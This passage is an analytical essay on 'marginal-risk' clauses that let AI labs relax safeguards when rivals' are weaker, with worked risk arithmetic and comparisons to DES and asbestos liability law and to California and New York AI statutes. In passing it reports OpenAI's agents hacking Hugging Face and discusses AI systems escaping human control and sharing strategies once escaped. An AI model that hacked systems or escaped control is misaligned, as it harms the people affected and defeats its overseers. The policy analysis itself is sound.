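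Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is stricter, because the rival's safeguards must be weaker and OpenAI's must stay stronger. But it is also looser in one respect, because it applies even if the rival has not released its dangerous system. OpenAI's announcement of the framework, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that releases one.

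The second condition concerns how much the change would add to total risk, and the fourth compares OpenAI's safeguards with its rival's. Neither limits the risk from OpenAI's own system. Suppose a rival's system has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe and OpenAI's has a 2% chance, which would rise to 14% if OpenAI relaxed its safeguards. If the two risks are independent, total risk would rise from 16.7% to 26.9%, so the second condition forbids the change. But if OpenAI's system would cause a catastrophe only in cases where the rival's does too, total risk stays at 15%. OpenAI could then meet every condition while making its own system seven times as likely to cause a catastrophe.

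OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, also takes into account the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The four conditions don't cover that judgement, so a rival's weak safeguards could influence it without any public announcement.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause. In August 2026 it tightened its safeguards, after its agents hacked Hugging Face and it found early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. This was a weak test of the clause, because OpenAI's own safeguards had failed. A rival with a similar clause could have tried to cite that failure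 to justify relaxing its safeguards.

That month, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing thresholds when it rated Astra the company's first Critical model. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a framework for its new practices. OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no replacement between 7 October and 9 November, so the April 2025 clause was probably still in force then.

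### Other companies' wording

The GovAI policy brief *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that 13 organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in their frameworks, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

Meta built the comparison with rivals into its "critical" threshold. A model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. This is the but-for test again, and it has the same problem with overdetermination. If Meta and a rival each released a model that would let a terrorist group carry out the same attack, neither model would be uniquely enabling. If Meta released first, its model would be critical only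 until the rival released its own, even though Meta's model had not changed.

When deciding how to release models below the critical threshold, Meta also weighed their benefits. Williams and colleagues point out that this could make Meta more willing to release a model with weaker safeguards, and other companies could then cite that release as a reason to weaken their own.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September 2025 but still allowed itself to adjust its security levels if a model's capabilities were not "meaningfully different" from those of publicly available models with weaker security. Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including models with publicly downloadable *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model). Amazon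 considered what a model added to "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other companies' models.

The choice of baseline matters more than these differences in wording. Williams and colleagues list four baselines a company could choose: human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. OpenAI, like Anthropic, uses more than one. It compares a model with the tools available in 2021 to decide whether the model has High biological capability, and it considers what competitors are doing now only when deciding how strong the safeguards must be.

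### Safeguards that protect nobody

Suppose a rival publishes the weights of a model that is as good at designing biological weapons as OpenAI's. Nobody can recall the weights, so an attacker blocked by OpenAI's filters can download that model instead. If every attacker can do this, the filters protect nobody but still block some biologists' harmless questions. Likewise, expensive security against theft of a model protects nobody when an equally capable one is free. Google DeepMind made a similar argument when it wrote that some protections have limited social value unless the whole field adopts them.

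Safeguards can be expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If a safeguard that expensive protected nobody, the money and staff would do more good elsewhere, perhaps in alignment research or pandemic defences.

Strict safeguards can increase total harm if they drive users to a less safe product. Suppose a careful company has 400 million users and its model seriously harms 1 in 10 million of them each year, or 40 people. A careless rival has 100 million users and harms 1 in a million, or 100 people, so the total is 140. If 100 million of the careful company's users get tired of refusals and switch to the rival, the careful company harms 30 people and the rival harms 200, for a total of 230. If the careful company instead keeps all its users by loosening its safeguards slightly, and harms 2 in 10 million of them,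 it harms 80 people and the rival still harms 100. The total is then 180, which is 50 fewer than when the safeguards stayed strict and users left.

Williams and colleagues accept that scaling back in such cases seems reasonable at first sight, but they note that a reputation for safety can also attract customers, partners and staff. If strict safeguards attract users, the last example would have the opposite result.

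Another argument for the clause is that it encourages honesty. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety but welcomes the marginal-risk section. Its author doesn't expect OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but thinks a promise to say so publicly and share the evidence is better than no promise. The clause could also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate, which is an advantage over a strict rule that a company under pressure would quietly break. But it may make it easier for OpenAI to have inadequate safeguards in the first place.

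### Three judgements about a rival

Before it relaxes anything, a company has to make three judgements, and Williams and colleagues think it could easily get each of them wrong.

A lab that uses such a rule must first establish that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold. Labs struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without determining whether the model needed them. A lab may have only public statements about a rival's model, and these can be incomplete or exaggerated.

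The company must then establish that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders may be unable to detect others from a model's behaviour. Two companies may use different techniques that work equally well. Companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring even their own safeguards, so they are unlikely to measure a rival's reliably.

Finally, the lab must show that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase total risk. To do this, it has to decide what counts as a meaningful increase and predict how attackers, users and the models will behave.

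If a company had an 80% chance of being right about each of these, and its errors were independent, it would be right about all three only 51% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, because a company that wants to release a model quickly has a motive to overrate its rival's capabilities, underrate its rival's safeguards and call the resulting increase small. Each of these mistakes favours relaxing. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the facts "rigorously" addresses this well if OpenAI applies it strictly, but then OpenAI may rarely be able to use the clause.

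### When total risk stays the same

For deliberate misuse, the crucial question is how many attackers would use the rival's model anyway. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with the rival's model and never with the careful company's. Let *s* be the share of attackers who would use the rival's model if the careful company kept its safeguards. If it relaxes them to the rival's level, every attacker can find a model that helps, so

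Increase in risk per attacker = 10% × (1 − *s*)

The clauses are meant for the case where *s* is 1. Relaxing then adds no risk, though it can if attackers do better with two models than with either one alone. If *s* is 0.3, relaxing raises the risk per attacker from 3% to 10%. Williams and colleagues give two reasons why *s* could be well below 1. Some attackers won't know that the rival's model can help them, and may instead use a better-known one. Others will find it hard to switch, especially from a chatbot to a downloadable model that they must run themselves.

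A rival's weak safeguards are hardly an excuse for relaxing when a model does harm by accident, because each company's users face the risk from the model they use. Williams and colleagues give the examples of chatbots that give bad health advice, encourage delusions or assist suicide attempts. In the earlier example, before anyone switched, the careful company had 400 million users and harmed 40 of them. If it relaxed until it was only slightly safer than its rival, harming 9 in 10 million users, it would harm 360 people, and the total for both companies would rise from 140 to 460. It would still be the more protective company, so the fourth of OpenAI's conditions does little to limit accidents at a company with many users. The second condition would have to limit them instead.

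Accidents that harm one user at a time mostly fall outside OpenAI's clause, which concerns harm to thousands of people or enormous economic damage. But the number of users also matters for some of the dangers the clause does cover. OpenAI worries about High cyber capability partly because it could increase the volume of ordinary attacks, and that volume may well depend on how many people have a capable model.

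Williams and colleagues think total risk is most likely to change when the danger is that an AI system escapes human control. In their example, one risky model has a 1% chance of causing such an event, and a second could double that chance. Doubling is roughly right if the models fail independently, but not if they share a flaw. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous, for instance by exchanging code and strategies. If such interactions caused a catastrophe in another 1% of cases, total risk would be about 3%.

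### Ten small steps

Even companies that judge every case correctly could gradually weaken the industry's standards. Suppose total risk is 10%, and every company regards an increase of less than one percentage point as too small to be meaningful. One company already has weak safeguards. Ten others relax theirs in turn, each adding half a point to the total left by the one before, and total risk rises to 15%.

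| Relaxation | Total risk afterwards (%) | Increase over the latest total (points) | Increase over the original total (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2nd | 11 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3rd | 11.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10th | 15 | 0.5 | 5 |

No company has made a meaningful change by its own standard, but total risk has risen by half. If the companies had used the original 10% as a fixed baseline, the second relaxation would already have reached the limit.

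The risk accumulates because every decision gets a new allowance, much as Aaronson's 2% would apply again to each new model. Each company's counterfactual difference of half a point is accurate, and the ten figures add up to the whole increase. A fixed baseline stops the allowance from renewing, but it raises a question of fairness, because the first company to relax its safeguards uses up an allowance that belongs to everyone.

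OpenAI's fourth condition also limits how far safeguards can weaken. If every company followed a rule to stay more protective than the rival it cited, the ten could approach the careless company's level but never go below it, and the careless company would have no weaker rival to cite. But Williams and colleagues quote no such condition from the other five companies' frameworks.

Standards could also collapse suddenly. Williams and colleagues think that, unless a government or regulator is able to intervene, a single defector could start a race to the bottom in which many companies lower their safeguards at once for fear of falling behind. If all ten companies in the example relaxed their safeguards in the same week, each could correctly say that its own decision added half a point, but the public would face an extra five points. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier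 AI, part II* called for collective action among the leading labs, combined with government intervention, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. A shared minimum standard would make a competitor clause much less necessary.

Relaxing safeguards can also make a rival's danger harder to undo. Suppose the rival's model adds five points to total risk through misuse, and any equally unsafe model would serve attackers just as well. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that a government will soon force the rival to withdraw its model. If the lab has relaxed its safeguards to the rival's level by then, the withdrawal won't reduce the risk, so the lab has added 20% × 5 = 1 point in expectation. If the lab looked only at today's risk, it would put its own contribution at zero. This objection doesn't apply when the rival has published its model's weights, since no government can get them all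 back.

### Airlines and virus laboratories

Williams and colleagues write that a regulator would hardly let an airline lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The comparison works well for accidents. A crash kills the people on that plane, most of whom would have been safe if their own airline had been careful, whatever other airlines did. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is similar. But the comparison works less well for an attacker who can choose between several AI models and needs only one that will help. In that case, one company's precautions may be useless if another takes none.

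The airline also has a regulator that can ground its careless competitor, and most people would want the regulator to do so. A company that relies on a competitor clause has usually assumed that no one will similarly stop a careless AI developer.

A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This comparison sets a minimum standard based on good practice, whereas a competitor clause lets a company move towards the weakest practice it can find.

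The brief itself offers a counterexample from biosecurity. If several laboratories already work with a virus, officials may consider the added risk from one more fairly low, whereas a new pathogen would bring new dangers. Williams and colleagues reply that biosecurity research, unlike frontier AI, has strict regulatory oversight.

Suppose each laboratory has a 0.1% chance per year of a leak. The eleventh adds about 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak, almost exactly as much as the first did, so its risk is low because it takes precautions, not because ten others exist. The existing laboratories are a reason to think that one more won't reveal much that is new to a would-be attacker, and perhaps a reason to let it open. But they don't justify letting it remove its air filters because another laboratory has faulty ones, which is closer to what the AI companies' clauses allow.

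### Open models and the EU Code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates security measures, such as protecting a model from theft, from safety measures, which affect how a model behaves and what people can do with it. According to Williams and colleagues, Commitment 6, on security, appears to let a company assess its risk relative to open models, whose weights anyone can download. They find it less clear whether Commitment 5, on safety, allows the same comparison.

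There is good reason to treat stolen weights and chatbot access differently. Someone who steals a model's weights has to run the model on their own computers, as they would with an open model, so the theft gains them very little if the open model is equally capable. A chatbot user doesn't need their own computers or technical skill, so relaxing the chatbot's safeguards could help attackers who could not have run the open model. Accidents also increase with the number of people using the chatbot, whatever other developers have released.

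In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which summarises its safety rules for the purposes of the Code and Californian law. Under this framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk enough. The rule doesn't mention competitors, so it is closer than the marginal-risk clause to a limit on the risk from OpenAI's own models. But OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable level of risk, and a company can be tempted to accept more risk when its rivals do.

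## Drug makers, asbestos employers and AI statutes

Courts have often had to decide what several careless people owe when any one of them may have done the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters with identical shotguns fired at the same bird at the same moment, and shot from one of the guns hit their companion. California's highest court held each hunter liable for the full damages unless he could prove that the shot hadn't come from his gun. As the New York Court of Appeals explained in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989), both hunters would otherwise keep quiet and the victim would get nothing. But the rule is fair only when there are few suspects, because each of two hunters is as likely as not to have caused the injury, whereas almost everyone in a group of 200 would be paying for an injury they didn't cause.

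### Pills that nobody could trace

Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a synthetic drug that mimics the hormone oestrogen. American companies sold it to prevent miscarriages from 1947 until 1971, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) banned that use because of evidence that it caused cancer in the daughters of women who had taken it. About 300 companies made DES using the same formula, and pharmacists usually dispensed whatever they had in stock. By the time the daughters fell ill, hardly any of them could find out which company had made the pills their mothers took.

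In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered a claim against five of the DES makers. It would not treat them like the two hunters, because the company responsible might not be among the five. It also rejected two arguments that the makers had acted together. The first was that they had relied on one another's testing and marketing, but companies in most industries do that, and the same reasoning would make almost any manufacturer liable for its competitors' products. The second relied on a 1972 case about blasting caps that had injured 13 children. In that case, six companies made up nearly the whole American industry and had left some of their safety work to a trade association, so they arguably controlled the risk jointly. The DES industry had at least 200 makers and no such arrangement.

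This suggests that labs A and B, which train their systems by the same flawed method, wouldn't be acting jointly even if one had copied the method from the other. But the few leading AI companies are closer in number to the makers of blasting caps, and the argument for joint control would be stronger if they left their safety testing to a common body.

The court instead divided the damages by market share. A plaintiff had to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company then owed a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills her mother took. If 1,000 daughters each suffer $1 million of damage and one company made 10% of the pills, that company probably injured about 100 of them. If it pays every daughter a tenth of her damages, it pays $100 million in total, which is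 about the damage its own pills caused.

Market share therefore estimates the probability that a company's own product caused the harm. This works because every pill was equally dangerous. A lab's share of the AI market is a much weaker measure of its share of the danger, since a careless lab with few customers may be more likely to cause a catastrophe than a careful one with many.

Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay even though it had probably played no part in the plaintiff's injury. He was right about any single daughter, since the company in the example is 90% likely not to have caused her illness. The majority's defence assumes that there are many daughters, so that the errors roughly cancel out.

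Israel's Supreme Court later made this a condition of proportional liability, according to Versa's *Carmel Haifa Hospital v. Malul* (2010), a summary of the judgment. A hospital had negligently delayed a caesarean, but nobody could tell whether the delay or the premature birth had caused the child's disabilities. An earlier panel had awarded 20% of the damages. On rehearing, the majority accepted such awards only where a defendant exposes a whole group to a risk and the usual standard of proof would err in the same direction every time. With a single victim, a defendant that caused no harm still pays part of the damages, and no other case offsets the error. The minority thought it fairer for a proven wrongdoer to bear the uncertainty than for an injured child to bear it.

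New York's rule depended even less on which company had caused the harm. With nearly 500 DES cases pending, the state's highest court decided in *Hymowitz* to base each company's liability on its share of the national market. In a passage quoted in *New York County DES Litigation*, the judges wrote that they measured each company's culpability by the risk it had created "to the public-at-large". A company had to pay even if it could prove it hadn't made a particular woman's pills. According to the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, the judges said that having made "a more identifiable pill" didn't reduce a company's culpability for selling the drug.

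New York's rule is closer to a rule against imposing risk. A company that sold DES for use in pregnancy endangered the public even if its pills never reached a particular plaintiff's mother, much as a lab that runs a dangerous system endangers people even if a rival's system fails first. But only people who had been injured could sue, so New York was still using risk to divide liability for harm that had already occurred.

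In 1984 Wisconsin's highest court had tried to be more exact by making each company liable in proportion to the risk it had created for the particular plaintiff, as assessed by a jury. The New York judges called this the most refined approach, but they didn't want juries to compare dozens of companies in hundreds of trials. That objection would matter less with four or five AI labs, where the main difficulty would be estimating the risk from each one.

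Washington's highest court presumed that the companies being sued had equal shares, and let each prove that its own was smaller. With four companies, each begins at 25%. If one proves that its share was only 5% and the other three prove nothing, those three must cover the remaining 95%, or about 32% each. A company's bill therefore depends partly on how good the other companies' records are. The rule is a reasonable way to compensate a victim in full, but it doesn't measure well what each company did.

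### Owing a share or owing the whole

English courts faced a similar problem with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos dust, usually decades after exposure. According to *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development in the law*, an article by the law firm CMS, there is broad agreement that a single fibre can start the disease. A worker who had breathed dust at several workplaces couldn't show that he would have stayed healthy if a particular employer had taken care. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, allowed such workers to sue anyway.

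The House of Lords had not yet decided how much each employer owed. Lawyers understood *Fairchild* to mean that any of them could be liable for all of the damages, as CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* explains. But in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006), the Lords held by four to one that each employer was liable only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, through section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006. As the UK Supreme Court later summarised the rule, anyone who wrongfully exposes a victim to a significant quantity of asbestos dust, and so creates a "material increase in risk", is jointly and severally liable if the victim develops the disease.

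Joint and several liability means each wrongdoer owes the victim the whole amount. The victim can collect it from any of them, though only once, and whoever pays can try to recover part of it from the others. Under *several* liability, the rule in *Barker* and *Hymowitz*, each owes only its own share. The difference is greatest when one of them can't pay. Suppose the damages are £300,000, and one employer was responsible for a third of a worker's exposure and another, now bankrupt, for two-thirds. Under *Barker*, the worker receives £100,000. Under the Act, the first employer pays the full £300,000 and is unlikely to recover any of it.

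Under several liability, each wrongdoer owes less as the number of wrongdoers grows. If labs using the same flawed method caused a catastrophe together, each would owe half of the damages if there were two labs and a fifth if there were five, just as their proportional shares of the risk shrank. Under joint and several liability, each lab would be liable to the victims for all of the damages however many labs there were, which resembles stand-alone risk and the NESS test. The labs would still split the damages among themselves, so the law can hold each wrongdoer fully liable to the victims and also assign it a share relative to the others.

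Liability for the full damages can be harsh on a defendant who contributed little. The asbestos rule offers some protection by making an employer liable only if it exposed the worker to a significant quantity of dust. An equivalent rule for AI might spare a company that had supplied only a few computers.

"Material increase in risk" is also ambiguous about the baseline, which seems not to matter much for asbestos but would matter for AI. Each extra exposure to dust normally adds some risk, so an employer increases a worker's risk compared with either clean air or the dust at the other workplaces. But if two labs share a flaw, each increases the risk by 20 points compared with a world where neither builds, and by nothing compared with a world where only the other does. A court applying the asbestos rule to the labs would have to choose a baseline, and neither lab would be liable under the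 second.

### Kaiserman's formula

In *Partial Liability* (2017), the philosopher Alex Kaiserman argues that joint and several liability burdens each wrongdoer too heavily, and that a defendant should be liable only to the degree that its wrongdoing contributed to the loss. Kaiserman bases this on corrective justice, the idea that compensation law exists to make wrongdoers repair what they have done.

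To apply the principle, one needs a way to measure contributions. In Kaiserman's account, a cause contributes more the closer it comes to being sufficient for the effect by itself:

Share of a cause = probability of the effect from that cause and the background conditions ÷ the sum of the same probabilities for all the causes

If the probabilities for two causes are 0.9 and 0.2, the first cause's share is 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.82, and the second's is 0.2 ÷ 1.1, or about 0.18. (The original article printed two equations the wrong way round, and these figures come from the *Partial Liability—Corrigendum* (2017).)

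For the safer lab and its rival, with stand-alone risks of 15% and 30%, the shares are 15 ÷ 45 and 30 ÷ 45, or one third and two thirds. The proportional share uses the same ratio. If the two systems together caused $900 billion of damage, the safer lab would owe $300 billion and the rival $600 billion. But Kaiserman divides a loss only among those who actually caused it. If the safer lab's system alone caused the damage, that lab would owe the full $900 billion, even though its system had been half as likely to fail as the rival's.

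A lab's expected share, calculated in advance, therefore differs from its proportional share. Suppose both labs run their systems, the failures are independent, and the two systems cause the catastrophe together if both fail. As before, there is a 10.5% chance that only the safer lab's system fails and a 4.5% chance that both do. The safer lab's expected share is 10.5 + 1/3 × 4.5 = 12 percentage points, while its proportional share is 13.5.

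The answer also depends on which facts we include in the background. Once both systems have failed, we know that both were flawed. If the background includes those flaws, either system alone was certain to cause the catastrophe, so the ratio between them is 1 to 1 instead of 1 to 2. The table gives the results in percentage points, both for independent failures and for the case where the safer lab's system fails only if the rival's does.

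| Measure | Safer lab, independent | Rival, independent | Safer lab, shared flaws | Rival, shared flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 13.5 | 27 | 10 | 20 |
| Expected share, flaws left out of the background | 12 | 28.5 | 5 | 25 |
| Expected share, flaws included | 12.75 | 27.75 | 7.5 | 22.5 |

How one applies the basic idea hardly matters when failures are independent, but when flaws are shared, the safer lab's figure can be anything from 5 to 10 points depending on that choice. Like the proportional share, the formula gives no answer for the three products that are dangerous only in combination.

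### Can one cause contribute more than another?

Shares like these measure something real only if one party can be more of a cause than another, an assumption Demirtas (2022) defends in *Causation comes in degrees*. Most theories of causation address whether something is a cause, a yes-or-no question. Demirtas replies that a belief is also either justified or not, yet one belief can be more justified than another.

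Demirtas also argues that the main theories of causation allow it to come in degrees. If three people carry a heavy table and the strongest holds up one end alone, that person transfers more energy to it than either of the others. If Suzy picks 600 apples and Billy picks 400, more of the result depends on Suzy. If someone with slightly outdated glasses crashes in a heavy rainstorm, the storm raised the probability of a crash more than the glasses did. I find each comparison natural, but they measure three different things.

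That variety troubles the critics. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, describes a dish of black beans and cilantro. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish because they make up most of it, though any other beans would have done. There is much less cilantro, but it comes closer to being necessary because nothing could replace it. Sartorio sees no principled way to decide which contributed more, and concludes that each is simply a cause and the question makes no sense.

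The same conflict arises among AI labs, because stand-alone risk measures something like sufficiency and counterfactual difference measures something like necessity. Suppose a third lab, C, joins the two that share a flaw carrying a 20% risk, and that C uses its own method, which carries an independent 10% risk. Lab A's stand-alone risk is 20%, and C's is 10%. Total risk is 28%. It would stay at 28% without A but fall to 20% without C, so C has the larger counterfactual difference, 8 percentage points compared with zero for A.

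Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, first argue that nobody needs degrees of causation, because whatever makes one party seem more of a cause can directly explain that party's greater responsibility. Suppose two people each pour ten litres of poison into a lake, and nearly all of one person's poison evaporates. The other is more responsible because they caused more pollution, and calling them more of a cause adds nothing to that explanation. Responsibility can also depend on something non-causal, such as the degree of negligence. If one director loses a company $1 million through mild negligence and another loses it $100,000 through gross negligence, the second may be more liable for the bankruptcy because they were more negligent.

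Their second argument is that no single scale could do everything people want from degrees of causation. One author of a paper may have had the idea, another may have put in the most hours, and a third may have written most of the words. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow limits how such rankings can be combined into an overall one. Suppose labs A, B and C rank in that order on one measure, in the order B, C, A on a second, and in the order C, A, B on a third. A is ahead of B on two of the three measures, B is ahead of C on two, and C is ahead of A on two, so majority rule gives no consistent order. Arrow proved that every other method of combining rankings also breaks at least one of a few mild conditions, such as the condition that no single ranking always decides the result.

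This second argument seems weaker for AI risk. Arrow's theorem applies to methods that use only the order of the labs. The measures of risk are all in percentage points, so one could average them and always get a consistent ranking. But somebody would have to choose each measure's weight, and nothing about causation determines the weights.

*Degrees of Token Causality* (Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg, 2026) uses evidence from psychology to reply to Sartorio and to Baron and colleagues. These critics suggest that people who call something a partial cause may be unsure whether it was a cause at all. But in one experiment about businesses dumping waste, some participants were completely confident that a business was a weak cause. People also give each cause less credit when there are more of them. In a cooking contest where one high score is enough to win, three team members who all score highly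 each get less credit than a single high scorer would.

That result suggests that reducing each lab's share as the number of labs grows matches how people naturally assign causal credit. It doesn't show that a moral limit should shrink in the same way. Illari and colleagues agree with their opponents that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. They defend degrees of causation mainly for use in science, where researchers may face over a hundred causes of obesity and need to know which to tackle first, and where having several scales for different purposes does no harm.

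If the critics are right, a causal share of 10 points is a ratio of stand-alone risks or, for the Shapley value, an average over the orders in which labs could join. It doesn't measure how much of the causing a lab did, so anyone who bases a constraint on it has to explain why that ratio or average matters morally. Proximate-cause probability avoids this problem because whether lab A's system did the damage is a yes-or-no question, and the probability of a yes can be 10% even if causation has no degrees.

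Courts can also keep dividing damages, since they need only a fair rule for sharing the bill. Such a rule is easier to justify when the harm has parts, as with DES, where different companies' pills caused different injuries. A single death has no such parts, and Baron and colleagues think it is never right to say that one killer caused more of a death than another. Extinction would be eight billion deaths, but a system that caused it would cause all of them, so they could not be divided among systems as the DES injuries could be among companies.

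### What the AI statutes count

Lawmakers in California and New York have avoided assigning developers shares of catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, meaning one of the most powerful AI models, will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. It must also involve a frontier model in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

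"Materially contribute" resembles the NESS test with a minimum size for the contribution. A developer can contribute materially to a disaster that would have happened anyway, so each of two labs with a shared flaw would have to count the full 20% risk. Each maker of the three jointly dangerous products would likewise have to count the full risk from them, if the products were frontier models and the disaster was of a listed kind. The safer lab would have to count its 15% risk without subtracting the 30% risk from the rival it displaced. The definition covers more than proximate-cause probability, because a model that helps a terrorist design a weapon contributes to the attack without carrying it out.

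SB 53 lets a developer exclude the risk from information its model provides if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a *foundation model*, a category that includes all the large general-purpose AI models. This exclusion resembles counterfactual difference, but its baseline leaves out other companies' AI. A developer can cite a textbook that contains the same instructions but not a rival's chatbot, so the rule is stricter than OpenAI's marginal-risk clause.

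The exclusion applies only to information. If a model hacks a power grid by itself, the harm isn't excluded just because a rival's model or a human hacker could have done the same. A separate exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, but only if the model didn't materially contribute. It is unclear whether a strong model contributes materially when it gives a weak one help that seems harmless, as in the tests by Jones and colleagues. It probably does if most attempts would fail without that help.

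It is also unclear whether a lab materially contributes to a disaster by making a rival hurry. Under the definition, the incident has to involve a frontier model, but not necessarily the lab's own. But a court would have to read "materially contribute" very broadly to include competitive pressure, so most induced risk probably falls outside the law.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, concerned harm that a developer's model "caused or materially enabled". Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. These conditions resemble the traditional legal treatment of intervening agents, but they don't excuse a developer merely because someone else acted deliberately. That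 version would also have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm.

The governor signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the ban on deployment. Its definition closely follows California's, including material contribution and the exclusion for public information. In both states, the definition now mainly determines which risks a developer has to assess and disclose. Neither law limits how much catastrophic risk a developer may create or requires the developer to compensate victims of a catastrophe.

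### When nobody is left to compensate

Rules for dividing compensation matter much less as the harm grows. Suppose the safer lab and its rival are each worth $1 trillion and together cause $10 trillion of damage. Under several liability, the safer lab owes about $3.3 trillion and its rival about $6.7 trillion. Under joint and several liability, each owes the full $10 trillion. Each goes bankrupt after paying $1 trillion under either rule, so the victims receive $2 trillion in both cases.

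The threat of having to pay damages also deters a lab less than it should. If a lab worth $1 trillion has a 15% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the public's expected loss is $1.5 trillion, but the lab's is at most $150 billion. If everybody dies, the lab pays nothing. Preventing such harms therefore also requires constraints that apply before they occur.

Market-share liability also suits AI catastrophes poorly because its errors cancel out over hundreds of injuries, and there may be only one AI catastrophe. It can also let a company escape liability by proving that someone else's product did the harm, but no developer can prove this in advance, since nobody yet knows whose system will fail. New York refused to let DES makers escape this way, so its version fits a future risk better.

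The burden of proof in the hunters' case could also apply to AI companies. The court wanted the hunters to explain what had happened because they were more likely to know. AI companies likewise know far more than the public about their own models, whereas DES makers knew no more than their victims about who had taken which pills. It therefore makes sense to require AI companies to show that a system is safe before they run it. This requirement would also help reduce the uncertainty about stand-alone risks, which outsiders can hardly estimate without the companies' evidence.

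In these cases, though, the courts divided liability among parties whose conduct was already wrongful, or allegedly wrongful. An asbestos employer breached its duty by exposing its workers to dangerous dust. Under *Barker*, its share of the total exposure affected how much it owed, not whether it had breached that duty. Similarly, the California judges noted that a drug maker couldn't escape liability merely by following government standards, and they used market share only to divide the damages. A constraint on AI developers has to first settle whether a lab may expose people to the risk at all, and an employer couldn't have justified exposing its workers by showing that other factories were dusty too.
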